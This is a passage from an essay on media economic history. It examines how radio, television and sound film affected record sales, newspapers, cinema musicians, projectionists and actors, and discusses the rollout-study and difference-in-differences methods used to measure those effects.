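The most common check compares earlier trends. If the places that got a technology first were already losing readers faster than the rest, the method will wrongly attribute an older decline to the technology, as a simple reading of the Post's figures after 1996 would. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, studied how local television stations affected American entertainers, and added the 1930 census to the data to run this test. Areas that would later receive a television signal were not losing entertainers any faster than other areas in the decade before. Passing this test doesn't prove that a comparison is sound, because places with similar past trends may still diverge for other reasons when the technology arrives.

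Placebo places, which were due to get the technology but did not, help with that problem because anything special about the places chosen for it should show up there too. Koenig could use such places because American regulators stopped issuing television licences in 1948, which delayed stations in the places next in line. There, the planned signal was associated with an estimated rise of about 5 per cent in the number of entertainers. The margin of error runs from a loss of roughly 10 per cent to a gain of more than 20, so the result is consistent with no effect but does not rule out a moderate loss. Koenig's placebo test for very high earnings was much more precise. Koenig also checked occupations that television should not have affected, including doctors and engineers, and found no jump in their top pay when a station opened.

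Television signals, shoppers and workers cross town boundaries, and these spillovers bias comparisons between towns. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) separates the bias into two parts. First, the technology changes outcomes in the comparison places, so they no longer show what would have happened without it. Second, places that have the technology are also affected by their neighbours having it, so the measured change is not the effect of their own adoption alone. If a town without a station picks up its neighbour's broadcasts and its theatres lose customers, the gap between the two towns shrinks and the study understates the damage. If its theatres instead gain performers who have left the neighbouring town, the study overstates the damage.

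Koenig dealt with this in two ways. When counting jobs, he classed every area that could receive a signal as affected, whether or not it had a station. When measuring top earnings, he repeated the analysis without the 154 areas that bordered a place with a station, and the results barely changed.

Staggered adoption, where places get the technology at different dates, causes a subtler problem. Researchers have usually put all the places and years into one regression, which allows for fixed differences between places and for changes common to every place in a given year. When adoption is staggered, this regression also compares places just getting the technology with places that already have it. Econometricians call these "forbidden comparisons".

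In a hypothetical example, one town gets television in year 2 and another gets it in year 3. The early town loses 5 newspaper readers in year 2 and another 15 in year 3. The late town loses none in year 2 and 5 in year 3. Comparing the early town with the late one between years 1 and 2 correctly gives a loss of 5. Comparing the late town with the early one between years 2 and 3 gives a gain of 10, because the early town lost 10 more readers than the late one. The regression averages the two results and gives a gain of 2.5 readers, although both towns lost readers in every year they had television.

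Published work on the media has the same problem. One study of American presidential elections from 1868 to 1928 estimated that each additional newspaper in a county raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), by De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, breaks that estimate down into effects in 10,077 combinations of county and election, and finds that the regression gave 4,605 of them a negative weight. The regression also tended to give more weight to early elections than to late ones. The estimate may still be right, but it can be trusted only if the effect of newspapers did not vary systematically with those weights. The paper reports that the original study analysed later elections separately because radio might have changed what newspapers did, which suggests that the effect could vary.

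*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with newer methods that avoid the forbidden comparisons. The sign changed in 12 to 15 per cent of cases, but much of this was noise. Hull puts the chance that an older estimate is statistically significant and has the wrong sign at 0.7 to 2.4 per cent. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) ran a similar test on business journals, whose subjects include platform launches and online sales, and found that the sign changed in 18 to 25 per cent of comparisons.

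The risk for media history is probably at the higher end, because television and broadband eventually reached almost everywhere. With one of the two newer methods, both Hull and Proserpio found fewer reversals when some places never got the technology. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille add that negative weights are more likely when a technology arrives by degrees, as broadband coverage did. A rollout study is therefore more trustworthy if it reports one of the newer estimates alongside the old kind.

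### Counting hours and shares of income

Earlier media researchers mostly measured how people spent their time. In the 1950s, Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues compared English children who had television at home with similar children who did not. They also surveyed children in Norwich before and after a transmitter opened there, in effect a small rollout study. Television took time mainly from radio, comics and the cinema, which met the same needs. In the 1960s, researchers in a dozen countries asked people to keep diaries of their day. Television owners spent less time than others on radio, films and books, but also on sleep and conversation.

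These studies are good evidence that watching television takes time from other activities. Most of them compared owners with non-owners, however, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of website users with non-users. Hours are also a poor guide to revenue unless the price that advertisers pay for an hour of attention stays the same. In *Trading Dollars for Dollars*, Gentzkow (2013) compared the internet with the arrival of radio and television and found no robust link between the growth of a new medium and a fall in that price. If that is right, an old medium loses advertising revenue mainly because its audience spends less time on it.

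In 1972 the American journalism scholar Maxwell McCombs made a claim about money that is almost the reverse of Riepl's. Using American figures for 1929 to 1968, he argued that consumers and advertisers spend a roughly constant share of national income on mass media, so a new medium has to take its revenue from older ones. In 1986, however, the economist William Wood found that the share was more constant over the long run than within shorter periods. In 1991 Wood and Sharon O'Hare found that American consumers had raised the share of income they spent on media during the 1980s, as cable television and video recorders spread.

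Older media can grow even if media spending remains a constant share of national income. If national income grows by 50 per cent while a new medium captures a quarter of all media spending, the older media still collect 12.5 per cent more than before (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125). A rising share does not show that a new medium left the others unharmed, because consumers can spend more on media in total and still cancel a newspaper. McCombs's rule describes total media spending, so a study of particular media has to measure separately which ones lose business to others.

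### What rollout studies leave out

Rollout studies compare places, so they cannot measure effects that occur everywhere at once. In the two-town example, newspaper sales fell by 5 copies in the town still waiting for television, and the calculation excludes that loss from television's effect. If television caused part of it, perhaps because national advertisers had moved their budgets to the networks and the newspaper had cut its coverage in both towns, the true effect was larger than 7 copies.

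The same limit applies to the internet. Bhuller and colleagues point out that Norwegians without broadband at home could still read news online at work or over a slow dial-up line. Print sales lost this way were lost in both connected and unconnected districts, so comparing the two would miss most of them.

Koenig finds that local television stations raised the share of entertainers with very high pay in their own areas, but the difference between areas with and without early stations had gone by 1970. Videotape, introduced in 1956, let producers film a show in one place and broadcast it nationally. Koenig uses this disappearance as a check that local stations had caused the earlier difference. Television still affected entertainers in 1970, but its effect had become national, so a comparison between local areas could no longer detect it.

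Rollout studies also usually count the jobs in a place, so like other job totals they do not show what happened to the workers who already held those jobs. Koenig tested whether entertainers had moved to other areas and found that television had almost no effect on the share who had recently moved, but this covers only people who were still entertainers at the time of the census. He also matched lists of television stars from 1950 to their own records in the 1940 census, and found that roughly 60 per cent had already been in the top tenth of earners before television. He did not trace the entertainers who left the occupation, which would take records that follow each person from one job to the next.

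## Radio, recorded music and newspapers, 1920 to 1950

American commercial radio began in November 1920, when KDKA went on the air in Pittsburgh. Anyone with a receiver could now get for free the music and news that record companies and newspapers sold. If new media leave old ones intact, radio should have done little harm to records and newspapers. Bhuller and colleagues repeat in passing the usual claim that music sales kept rising after broadcasting began.

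The economist Stan Liebowitz disputes this, arguing in *The Elusive Symbiosis* (2004) that radio did not raise record sales and probably reduced them. The paper accompanies his *Statement before the Committee on the Judiciary Regarding HR 848*, a bill to make radio stations pay for the recordings they play.

### Record sales

Radio can affect record sales in two ways. People may listen to the radio instead of playing records, which Liebowitz calls the substitution effect. They may also hear a song they like and buy it, which he calls the exposure effect. Exposure can sell a particular record without raising total sales, because listeners may buy it instead of another. Record companies have often paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice known as payola, but this shows only that each company gained from airplay, perhaps at its rivals' expense.

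The record counts below are Census Bureau figures, transcribed in the blog post *Record Sales By The US Census* (2023). The numbers of homes with a radio are estimates from *Radio Today* (1939), a trade magazine. Dollar values are not adjusted for price changes.

| Year | Records made (millions) | Value ($ millions) | Homes with a radio (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 82 | 26.8 | 3.5 |
| 1927 | 106 | 31.8 | 6.5 |
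| 1929 | 105 | 34.1 | 9.0 |
| 1931 | 31 | 7.7 | 14.0 |
| 1933 | – | 2.5 | 20.4 |
| 1935 | – | 3.7 | 22.9 |
| 1937 | – | 7.8 | 26.7 |
| 1939 | – | 19.8 | 28.0 (end of 1938) |

From 1925 to 1929 the value of records rose by 27 per cent while the number of radio homes more than doubled, so the usual statement is true of those years. But sales had already fallen a long way by 1925. Using the record industry's figures, Liebowitz finds that revenue dropped by almost half in the early and mid-1920s, although the economy grew by 48 per cent between 1921 and 1928. On his figures, sales were roughly flat in the late 1920s and stayed well below their 1921 level.

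The number of records sold may have fallen less than revenue. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Rise, Fall, and Rise of the Recording Industry* puts 1921 sales at 100 million records, and the Census count for 1925 is less than a fifth below that. Either prices fell sharply or the two counts are not comparable. Time's *Music: Phonograph Boom* reports that sales at Victor, the largest company, had fallen by nearly 50 per cent by 1925, but Victor also made phonographs, so that figure may not reflect record sales alone.

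Radio is an obvious possible cause of this first fall, but only about one home in eight had a radio by 1925. Radio could have halved record revenue by itself only if those homes had accounted for about half of all spending on records and then stopped buying almost entirely. That is conceivable, since Liebowitz notes that better-off people bought both radios and records. But the Post says record sales were already dropping when radio arrived, and Liebowitz measures the fall from 1921, the end of a seven-year boom in which sales had doubled.

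The fall in record sales after 1929 was larger and is harder to explain without radio. Liebowitz reports that sales dropped by more than 90 per cent from 1929 to 1933, while GDP fell by 26 per cent. Cinema attendance was back to its earlier level by 1935, but record sales took far longer to recover. His regressions for 1973 to 2000 suggest that American album sales per person change by about 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent change in income. If the same was true in the 1930s, lost income would have cut record sales by roughly half, and other causes would have had to cut the remainder by about four-fifths.

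Radio was probably one of the other causes, because the number of homes with a radio more than doubled in those four years. But the income estimate comes from much milder recessions. Households short of money could also keep playing the records they already owned, whereas cinemagoers had to pay for every film.

Record sales then grew eightfold from 1933 to 1939, when radio was already in most homes. Radio Age, the magazine of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), credited broadcasters with the revival, dating it to 1937, when stations across the country began playing Tommy Dorsey's "Marie". RCA owned both the Victor record company and the NBC network, so it had an interest in crediting radio. Incomes were also recovering, and jukebox operators had become important buyers of records. In 1939 sales were still only 58 per cent of their 1929 value.

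All of this evidence consists of national totals. For comparison, Liebowitz looked at Britain, where the BBC had a legal monopoly and played little pop music until the late 1960s. Private stations began opening in 1973. If airplay raised total sales, British sales should then have gained on American ones, but from 1973 to 2000 album sales per person grew 2 per cent less in Britain than in the United States. When adjusted for Britain's slower income growth, British sales grew 4 per cent more, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

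Studies of American cities have found opposite effects of radio on music sales. Liebowitz compared 99 cities between 1998 and 2003 and estimated that album sales would rise by almost 30 per cent if people listened to an hour less of music radio a day, a result of borderline statistical significance. Dertouzos, whom the National Association of Broadcasters hired, also studied 99 cities and attributed 14 to 23 per cent of music sales to airplay. According to Liebowitz, the association refused to share the data, so the two could not find out why their results differed.

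There is moderate evidence that radio reduced record sales between 1921 and 1933, but only weak evidence about how much. It is uncertain whether radio helped sales after 1937. Stations were playing more records by then, and Liebowitz accepts that the effect may have changed as records improved. His claim that radio did not expand the record market in the first decade is much better supported than his claim that radio greatly harmed it.

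### Newspapers

Newspapers kept their readers far better than record companies kept their customers. Moeller's master's essay, *Entry and Exit in the United States Local Daily Newspaper Industry* (2016), shows that total daily circulation rose until the 1960s. Circulation per person peaked around 1950, more than a decade after most homes had a radio. The number of daily papers fell, but that decline began in the 1910s, before broadcasting.

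Rising circulation does not rule out harm, so Moeller compared about 1,400 counties between 1932 and 1948. In a simple model, counties with more radios had more newspapers, perhaps because richer and better-educated places had more of both. After the model accounted for the number of newspapers in each county four years earlier, more radios were associated with fewer newspapers. The sign also reversed in Gentzkow's study of the Washington Post.

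The second model implies that radio mainly kept new papers from opening. In a county at the 75th percentile of radio ownership, a first newspaper needed about 30,000 more people to open than in a county with median ownership. An existing paper with no rival needed only about 1,000 more to stay open. But counties did not acquire radios at random, and Moeller had no instrumental variable for radio ownership, so these numbers are suggestive at best.

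Newspaper publishers saw radio as a threat and tried to restrict it. Under pressure from the press, the British government included a rule in the BBC's first licence that any news it broadcast had to be bought from agencies. *The New York Times and the Market for Local News* (George and Waldfogel, 2006) notes that American newspapers also tried to limit competition from radio. In 1933 the Associated Press stopped supplying news to the radio networks, and that December, in talks at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, the networks agreed to stop gathering their own. In return, a new Press-Radio Bureau gave them material for two five-minute bulletins a day. The networks could not sell the bulletins to sponsors and had to broadcast them late enough that most people could already have read the morning or evening paper.

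The agreement did not bind independent stations, which bought news from new agencies set up to serve them. In 1935 two established agencies, United Press and the International News Service, began selling news to broadcasters, and the restrictions soon became ineffective. Newspaper circulation kept rising afterwards, so the agreement cannot explain why newspapers survived.

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed a research project on radio at Princeton, found in *Radio and the Printed Page* (1940) that people with less income and education were more likely to prefer radio for news, while the better educated preferred print. Many people who followed the news closely used both, and he thought radio could increase newspaper reading by making people curious about events. As with the Washington Post and its website, though, a taste for news could also explain why the same people used both,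 so his findings describe the audience well but are weak evidence that radio led people to read newspapers.

Newspapers may also have kept their readers while losing some of their importance. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, the turnout study that De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined, also found that newspapers' effect on presidential turnout shrank after radio and television arrived, while their effect on congressional turnout stayed about the same. A likely reason is that broadcasters covered presidential candidates well and local ones badly. If so, newspapers fit Riepl's law in its original sense, in which an old medium survives by serving a narrower purpose.

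Radio's effect on newspaper advertising revenue is harder to judge. Radio sold airtime to some of the same companies that bought space in newspapers, and its revenue grew in the 1930s while newspapers' advertising revenue slumped. But the Depression would have cut newspaper advertising anyway, and comparing national totals cannot separate the two causes.

### Musicians

Radio threatened musicians more directly than it threatened reporters. Music filled about two-thirds of network airtime between 1927 and 1932, and because one broadcast could reach many listeners, it should have reduced the work available to musicians. But stations also had to hire musicians, and radio might have given people a taste for live music.

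Mauri's *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star* is the closest thing to a modern rollout study of this period. It uses the complete American censuses of 1920 and 1930 to compare 3,063 counties by the share of people with a radio at home and the share who worked as musicians. The number of musicians relative to the population rose by about a sixth overall, but in a simple regression, counties with more radios had fewer musicians.

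To isolate radio's effect, Mauri used the fact that AM signals travel further over some kinds of ground than others. She calculated the size of the area from which each county could receive a signal, given the surrounding soil, water and hills, and used this as an instrument for radio ownership. The overall estimate then changed from negative to slightly positive and was not statistically significant.

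That average combines gains in less urban counties with losses in more urban ones. A 10-point rise in radio ownership raised the share of musicians by about 2 per cent of the county average in counties that were half urban, and lowered it by about 5 per cent in counties that were 90 per cent urban. Mauri suggests that radio replaced live music in cities that already had plenty of it, and created demand for it in places that had little.

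This is better evidence than any of the national series, but it is still uncertain. The estimates that vary with urbanisation have wide margins of error. Soil that carries radio signals well may also be good farmland, so the instrumental variable could partly reflect local prosperity. By 1930 sound films were also putting cinema musicians out of work, mainly in cities, which could explain some of the urban loss.

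In the 1930s and 1940s, the main threat to radio musicians was the phonograph record. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter 1953) describes how musicians at first played on the air unpaid for the publicity, until their union set wage scales. Stations then automated the musicians' work by playing records instead, and often misled listeners into thinking the performance was live.

The American Federation of Musicians first tried quotas. In 1937 it threatened a national radio strike. The networks and their affiliates were spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, and they agreed to spend another $2 million. The Justice Department advised that the agreements were illegal, and nobody renewed them when they expired in 1940. The number of stations kept growing after that, but they employed fewer staff musicians.

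James Petrillo, who became the union's president that year, argued that musicians were unusual among displaced workers because they made the product that replaced them. On 1 August 1942 he stopped all union members from making records. His targets were jukeboxes, which took 19 per cent of record sales, and above all radio stations, which bought only 1 per cent but used records for more than half of the music they broadcast. He did not object to records for home use, which made up about 80 per cent of sales. He wanted stations that could afford it to hire more players, and from February 1943 he asked record companies to pay into a fund for unemployed musicians.

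The companies were slow to give in. They had stockpiled recordings before the ban, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many records they could press. Decca signed in September 1943, but Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944, when their stars were threatening to leave for Decca. By then the union had refused to go back to work despite an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt.

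Under the settlement, companies paid the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents on most records, and 2.5 per cent of the price of the most expensive. The fund collected more than $4.5 million by the end of 1947, and the union spent it on nearly 19,000 free concerts and dances. These gave musicians more than 450,000 engagements, at about $10 each. The fund was one of the first large welfare funds that American employers financed through a union contract, but it paid for occasional evenings of work and did not bring back steady jobs.

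Under the settlement, radio stations paid no more for records than before and had no new duty to hire musicians. The Lea Act of 1946 then banned the union from making stations pay for standby musicians they did not need. By 1949, only 501 of more than 2,100 AM stations employed musicians all year round, with 2,450 on staff. Radio employed several thousand more for single engagements, but its permanent jobs were about a ninth of the 22,000 that cinemas had provided in 1926.

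British broadcasting shows that this outcome depended on rules as well as technology. The BBC employed its own orchestras and limited the hours it played records, by one account because of an agreement with the Musicians' Union. Its musicians kept work that American stations had given to records.

### Scoring the case

The table applies the five outcomes and the 10 per cent threshold, and rates the evidence that radio caused each change.

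| Outcome | Music | Newspapers | Evidence that radio was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience for the old medium | Substitution: record sales down about 65% from 1921 to 1938 | Complementarity: circulation up in total and per person by 1950 | Moderate for a loss of record sales, weak for a gain in newspaper circulation |
| Revenue of its firms | Substitution to 1939, then a recovery | Unclear | Moderate for records before 1933, otherwise weak |
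| Jobs in the old medium | Inconclusive for live musicians: losses in large cities, gains in smaller places | Unknown | Moderate for musicians |
| Jobs in the new medium | Up from nothing, but few steady jobs for musicians | Up from nothing | Strong |
| Incumbent workers | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Whether radio seems to have hurt record companies depends on the end date. By Liebowitz's figures, their revenue after adjusting for prices was a third higher in 1950 than in 1921, which would count as radio complementing records. But the population had also grown, and revenue per person was slightly lower. An investor who held on for thirty years might have considered radio harmless, but someone working in a record factory in 1930 would have lived through a collapse that lasted most of a decade.

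Nobody appears to have tracked the individual musicians, record workers or reporters of 1920 through these years. Membership of the musicians' union fell by nearly a third between 1929 and 1934, but it included part-time players, and the Depression and sound film arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Musicians who left the union may or may not have found other work.

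## Sound film and the people who worked in cinemas

Few records show what became of musicians who lost work between the wars, but in 1931 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted the jobs that sound film had removed from American cinemas and traced some of the musicians who had held them. Large city cinemas had accompanied silent films with a pit orchestra, and neighbourhood ones with a pianist or an organist. According to *Music History* (2010), a retelling of the historian Robin Kelley's work in *Allegro*, the magazine of New York's musicians' union, 22,000 musicians played in cinema pits in 1926, a fifth of the national union's members.

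In August of that year the film Don Juan came out with a synchronized recorded score. A cinema with the right equipment no longer needed musicians in the pit. This is the plainest form of the automation channel, because the machine did the musicians' task in the same building for the same audience. The reach channel also applied, because an orchestra still had to play the score once, in a studio, for every cinema that showed the film.

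### The musicians' jobs

Cinemas adopted sound quickly. In August 1927 there were 140 sound machines in the United States. By January 1929, 1,300 theatres had sound, and two years later 13,128 of the country's 21,993 theatres did.

The bureau could count the job losses because members of the American Federation of Musicians who worked in theatres paid 2 per cent of their income into a union fund. In 1928–29, 19,780 of them paid. The number fell to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 in 1930–31, a loss of 9,985 musicians, or about half. The bureau's article gives the loss as 9,885, apparently a subtraction error, and film histories such as *The Birth of the Talkies* repeat it. In New York City, the number of theatre musicians fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931. The national count misses the earliest dismissals because it begins two years after *Don Juan*. It also leaves out musicians who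 did not belong to the union.

The bureau found that the recorded score did more damage than the recorded speech that gave the "talkies" their name. Whether a theatre kept its players depended on what else they did there. At the Roxy or the Capitol in New York, an orchestra of 50 to 75 also gave a concert and accompanied a vaudeville show. Smaller theatres that combined films with vaudeville still needed their 7 to 40 players. The "straight" picture houses, by far the most numerous theatres in the country, showed only films, so their one to seven musicians had no other work there.

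The bureau chose Washington, DC, for a closer study because it thought the Depression had hurt the city less than any other of its size, and because every cinema there had installed sound by mid-1930. The cinemas were segregated, and the bureau counted those for white and Black audiences separately.

| Washington theatres | Musicians before October 1930 | Musicians afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
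| 3 large downtown theatres with stage shows | 78 | 61 | −22% |
| 5 first-class downtown picture houses | 58 | 8 | −86% |
| 28 smaller or neighbourhood picture houses | 34 | 1 | −97% |
| 12 theatres for Black audiences | 23 | 2 | −91% |

The theatres for white audiences also dropped all eight of their relief players, bringing their total loss to 108 musicians, or 60 per cent. Theatres for Black audiences dropped 21 musicians. The large theatres lost more musicians than the bureau had expected from its national study, which reported that sound had eliminated no musicians' jobs in such theatres.

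The date in the table is the date of a contract. Washington's first sound equipment arrived in December 1927, but most of the musicians kept their jobs until October 1930, when the union and the theatre owners signed a new agreement and nearly all the dismissals came at once. The old contract had delayed the dismissals by months in some theatres and perhaps by more than two years in others.

Owners had a strong motive to renegotiate. By Allegro's figures, sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost almost $50,000 a year, so the equipment could pay for itself in two to four months. Small cinemas had less to save. The only neighbourhood cinema organist who kept a job in Washington earned $75 a week, or $3,900 a year, and saving that wage would take between two and four years to cover the cost of the equipment. Small cinemas presumably bought it mainly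 because audiences wanted sound films. Some in Washington could not afford it and closed.

Audiences wanted sound films. Weekly attendance at American cinemas rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. That 80 per cent growth would have protected many jobs if sound had only let each musician do somewhat more. But in cinemas that showed only films, the machine did all the playing, so a larger audience created no work for musicians. Bessen says that in this extreme case, demand stops mattering.

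### The projectionists

The same machines improved the position of projectionists. A silent projector needed one operator with a boy to help, while a sound projector needed two licensed operators in most theatres with a union contract. The union that represented projectionists, stagehands and studio mechanics grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. The five largest theatre chains claimed that the 13,000 theatres with sound had hired more operators than the roughly 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs.

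If that were true, sound would have raised the number of jobs in cinemas. The bureau had no figures to check the claim, and the union's own growth, about 7,700 members, falls short of it. The Washington figures also cast doubt on it. Before sound, the theatres for white audiences had 69 licensed operators and 34 assistants, 103 people in all. Afterwards they had 107 licensed operators and no assistants. The number of licensed operators rose by 55 per cent, but the projection booths employed only four more people. If assistants in other cities had also been outside the union until their promotion, much of its growth came from people who already worked in the booths.

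Projectionists did very well from sound film. Assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40, and experienced operators in the large downtown theatres went from $65 to $80. According to *Labor Troubles*, a chapter of a film history, sound gave the projectionists' union much more power because no show could go on without its members. In Minneapolis, after the union had demanded crews of three, the State Theater settled the dispute by adding a second operator to every shift and paying each projectionist $150 a week. Crew size therefore depended on bargaining as well as on the equipment.

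Hardly any of this helped the musicians. The two unions had agreed to support each other in strikes, but they had no arrangement for musicians to become projectionists. Many of the projection jobs in Washington went to people who did not need them, as 38 of the city's projectionists also had regular work elsewhere, including 18 in the federal government.

### Where Washington's musicians went

A year after the dismissals, the bureau's investigator looked for 101 musicians who had lost their jobs in Washington's white theatres, but did not look for the musicians from the city's Black theatres.

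| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music, including teaching and radio | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No work, but support from a spouse or children | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Not found | 8 |

Of the 73 musicians whom the investigator could trace and who were still in the city, 11 (15 per cent) had full-time work in music and 30 per cent had no work at all. Even the figure of 11 overstates the demand for musicians, because some hotels and restaurants had dismissed their own players and hired better ones from the theatres. Of the 443 union members in Washington who relied on music as their main income, only 210 had permanent or temporary work as musicians.

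Radio was the only growing employer of musicians. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But in four weeks of April 1931, 81 players there shared $5,086, about $16 a week each, while a musician in a large theatre earned $80 a week. The union's president estimated that 500 to 600 musicians in the whole country made a living from radio, a small fraction of the number cinemas had dismissed.

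The investigator also interviewed about 50 of the musicians at home. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at the same theatre for $10, plus $15 for handling its advertising, and later became an assistant manager elsewhere at $40. A widow with two children went from $42.50 a week at the organ to about $25 in a clothing shop. A few were better off. One man had been studying law while he played, and began to practise a week after his dismissal. Another had an advertising business on the side, which grew once he worked on it full time. Older players with no second trade had the worst prospects. One of them, a 53-year-old violinist or concert master who had led several orchestras, now divided his time between a band and a music shop.

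The bureau found only two or three cases of destitution, but it called the adjustment extremely painful and reported that most of the people it interviewed hoped to return to music. The survey covers only one city over one year, and it has no comparison group of musicians who kept their jobs.

### Film actors

Sound did not replace actors, but it changed the skills they needed. According to *When the Talkies Came to Hollywood* (1956), almost anyone could pass as an actor in silent pantomime, but acting with the voice was harder. The first recording equipment added to the difficulty by distorting the letter s so badly that "success" in one early talkie sounded like "shuckshesh".

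Film historians have long told stories of silent stars whose careers ended with the arrival of sound. Hanssen (2020), in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, tested these stories using data on nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. The hazard rate, the chance that an actor still working would make their last film in a given period, was much higher during the transition to sound than before it, for both minor actors and stars.

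The risk of an actor's career ending never returned to its silent-era level. Hanssen estimates that the rate at which careers ended was 30 to 50 per cent lower in the silent era than during the transition to sound, but only 10 per cent lower once sound was established. If 20 of every 100 actors had dropped out each year during the transition, for example, 10 to 14 would have done so in the silent era and 18 in the established sound era. The estimates imply that careers ended 1.3 to 1.8 times as often in established sound films as in silent ones.

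Over the same years, the number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because sound had increased demand for films. Judged by the number of jobs, sound was therefore good for actors, but those already working in 1927 faced a higher risk of never working in film again. The Depression overlapped with the sound era and could explain some of the higher risk after the transition, but it is less likely to explain the jump during the transition.

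### Vaudeville and touring theatre

Film also took audiences from live performers (the competition channel), and began doing so long before it had sound. In 1917 a touring drama company could play in 1,500 American theatres. By 1927 fewer than 500 were left, and some of those showed films five nights a week. When Ethel Barrymore toured 66 cities in 1931, only 28 of the buildings she played in had opened as theatres for drama, and 15 of those had become picture houses. Elsewhere she performed in cinemas, lodges and school halls.

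Vaudeville collapsed later and more completely. The country had 907 vaudeville theatres in 1919 and almost 1,000 in 1922. By 1931 the Palace in New York was the only one still presenting top-level, or "big time", vaudeville, and a few minor houses were barely surviving. Owners had turned the rest into cinemas. Some cinemas kept a few vaudeville acts, but when the Depression forced them to cut costs, managers dropped the acts first because they believed that the film drew the crowd. They dismissed the musicians and backstage crew at the same time.

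Bakker (2007), in *Structural Change and the Growth Contribution of Services*, divides the decline of live entertainment into two stages. Silent film first replaced small-town touring shows, and sound film then replaced much of the expensive entertainment of the big cities. Just before sound film arrived, Americans spent $1.33 a head on theatre and $3.59 on films. In 1938 they spent $0.45 on theatre and $5.11 on films, and film's share of the total had risen from 73 to 92 per cent. The Depression must have reduced spending on theatre tickets, which cost far more than cinema tickets, but it does not explain why spending on films rose.

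Bakker illustrates the reach channel with Charlie Chaplin. At nineteen, Chaplin could play at most three London music halls in an evening, and five years later he was appearing in thousands of cinemas at once. His pay rose from $150 a week in 1913 to about $13,000 in 1918. The number of actors per person in the United States grew quickly before cinema and then stagnated.

*At the origins of increased productivity growth in services* (Bakker 2004), an earlier version of the research, estimates that replacing the film entertainment of 1938 with live performances would have taken about three million additional workers in the United States. This does not mean that film eliminated three million jobs, because people would never have bought that much live entertainment at live prices. Most of the hours they spent in the cinema were extra entertainment that they bought only because it was cheap.

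### The campaign against recorded music

The musicians' union fought the change with some early success. In 1927 its members in St Louis struck twice and won seven weeks of full pay without playing, while the films supplied the music. Some theatres elsewhere paid their orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. Strikes the next year in Chicago, Seattle, Omaha and Des Moines did not stop the dismissals.

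The national leadership then turned to publicity. The 2 per cent levy, which later gave the bureau its figures, paid for the campaign, and the fund held $1.5 million by the end of 1928. TIME described one advertisement that appeared in about 600 newspapers. It showed a robot tearing at the strings of a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The union used it to ask whether the substitution for real music was a success. Joseph Weber, the union's president, estimated that 10,000 musicians were out of work, but insisted that the union was not trying to hold back any industry.

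The public was not persuaded. Sound films were popular, and they gave every audience the same music, whereas the accompaniment to silent films had varied between cinemas. The New York local preferred measures aimed at income, and in 1929 its members proposed royalties on sound films and a 25 per cent increase in the price of recorded music, with the money going to unemployed musicians. The local also admitted no more than 20 new members a month and raised its joining fee to $100, which protected existing members but made it harder for newcomers to enter the trade.

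In 1936 the local tried to win the jobs back. Nearly 5,000 people came to a meeting at the Manhattan Opera House, and pickets took 50,000 badges calling for live music to cinemas across the city. The last target was the RKO chain, which had turned vaudeville houses into cinemas. At the national convention in June 1937 the leadership rejected the local's proposals, including a recording ban like the one the leadership itself imposed in 1942. The local called off its strike the next month. By then most of the theatre jobs had been gone for six years or more.

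The projectionists could bargain over a job that the owners still needed someone to do. The musicians had similar leverage only while their contracts lasted. After that, they could appeal only to audiences, who were content with the recorded score.

### Separating sound from the Depression

British cinemas went through the same change, but the evidence on its size is poor. In September 1928 the Australian and N.Z. Press Association's *Talking Films* reported a forecast that two-thirds of Britain's cinema musicians would lose their work within two years. The union was asking cinemas to keep at least one-third of them, partly as a reserve for when the machinery broke down. The same report predicted another 50,000 dismissals in America, which by the union's count was more than twice the number of musicians cinemas there had ever employed, so its British forecast deserves little weight.

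Izod (2020), in *When Squawkies Became Talkies*, found from union records and the trade press that cinema owners were eager to dismiss their orchestras as soon as they could. The dismissals added to the unemployment that the slump had already caused in British entertainment, and left the union with less money to support its members. When an MP asked for numbers in December 1929, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, replied that she had no reliable information and no special help to offer (Hansard, 1929). In 1931 she reported that 4,478 people had registered as wholly unemployed musicians that June, but she could not say how many of them had lost their work to sound film, and she doubted that any earlier figure existed for comparison (Hansard, 1931).

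In the United States, more than half of the loss in the union's count had happened by 1929–30, when attendance was still rising. *When the Talkies Came to Hollywood* dates the Depression's arrival in the film business to about 1932. That may be slightly late, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics was already reporting smaller audiences in August 1931, but most of the dismissals came before either date. Studio employment fell by only 3 per cent, from 19,602 people in 1929 to 19,037 in 1933, according to *Evidence study no. 25 of the motion picture industry* (1935).

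The strongest comparison comes from Washington, where picture houses for white audiences cut their musicians by 90 per cent but kept all their projectionists, and theatres with stage shows kept most of their musicians. The Depression does not easily explain this pattern, because a slump should have hurt everyone who worked in the same building. Recorded scores do explain it, because they replaced only the musicians who accompanied films. Sound film therefore almost certainly caused most of the job losses among cinema musicians up to 1931.

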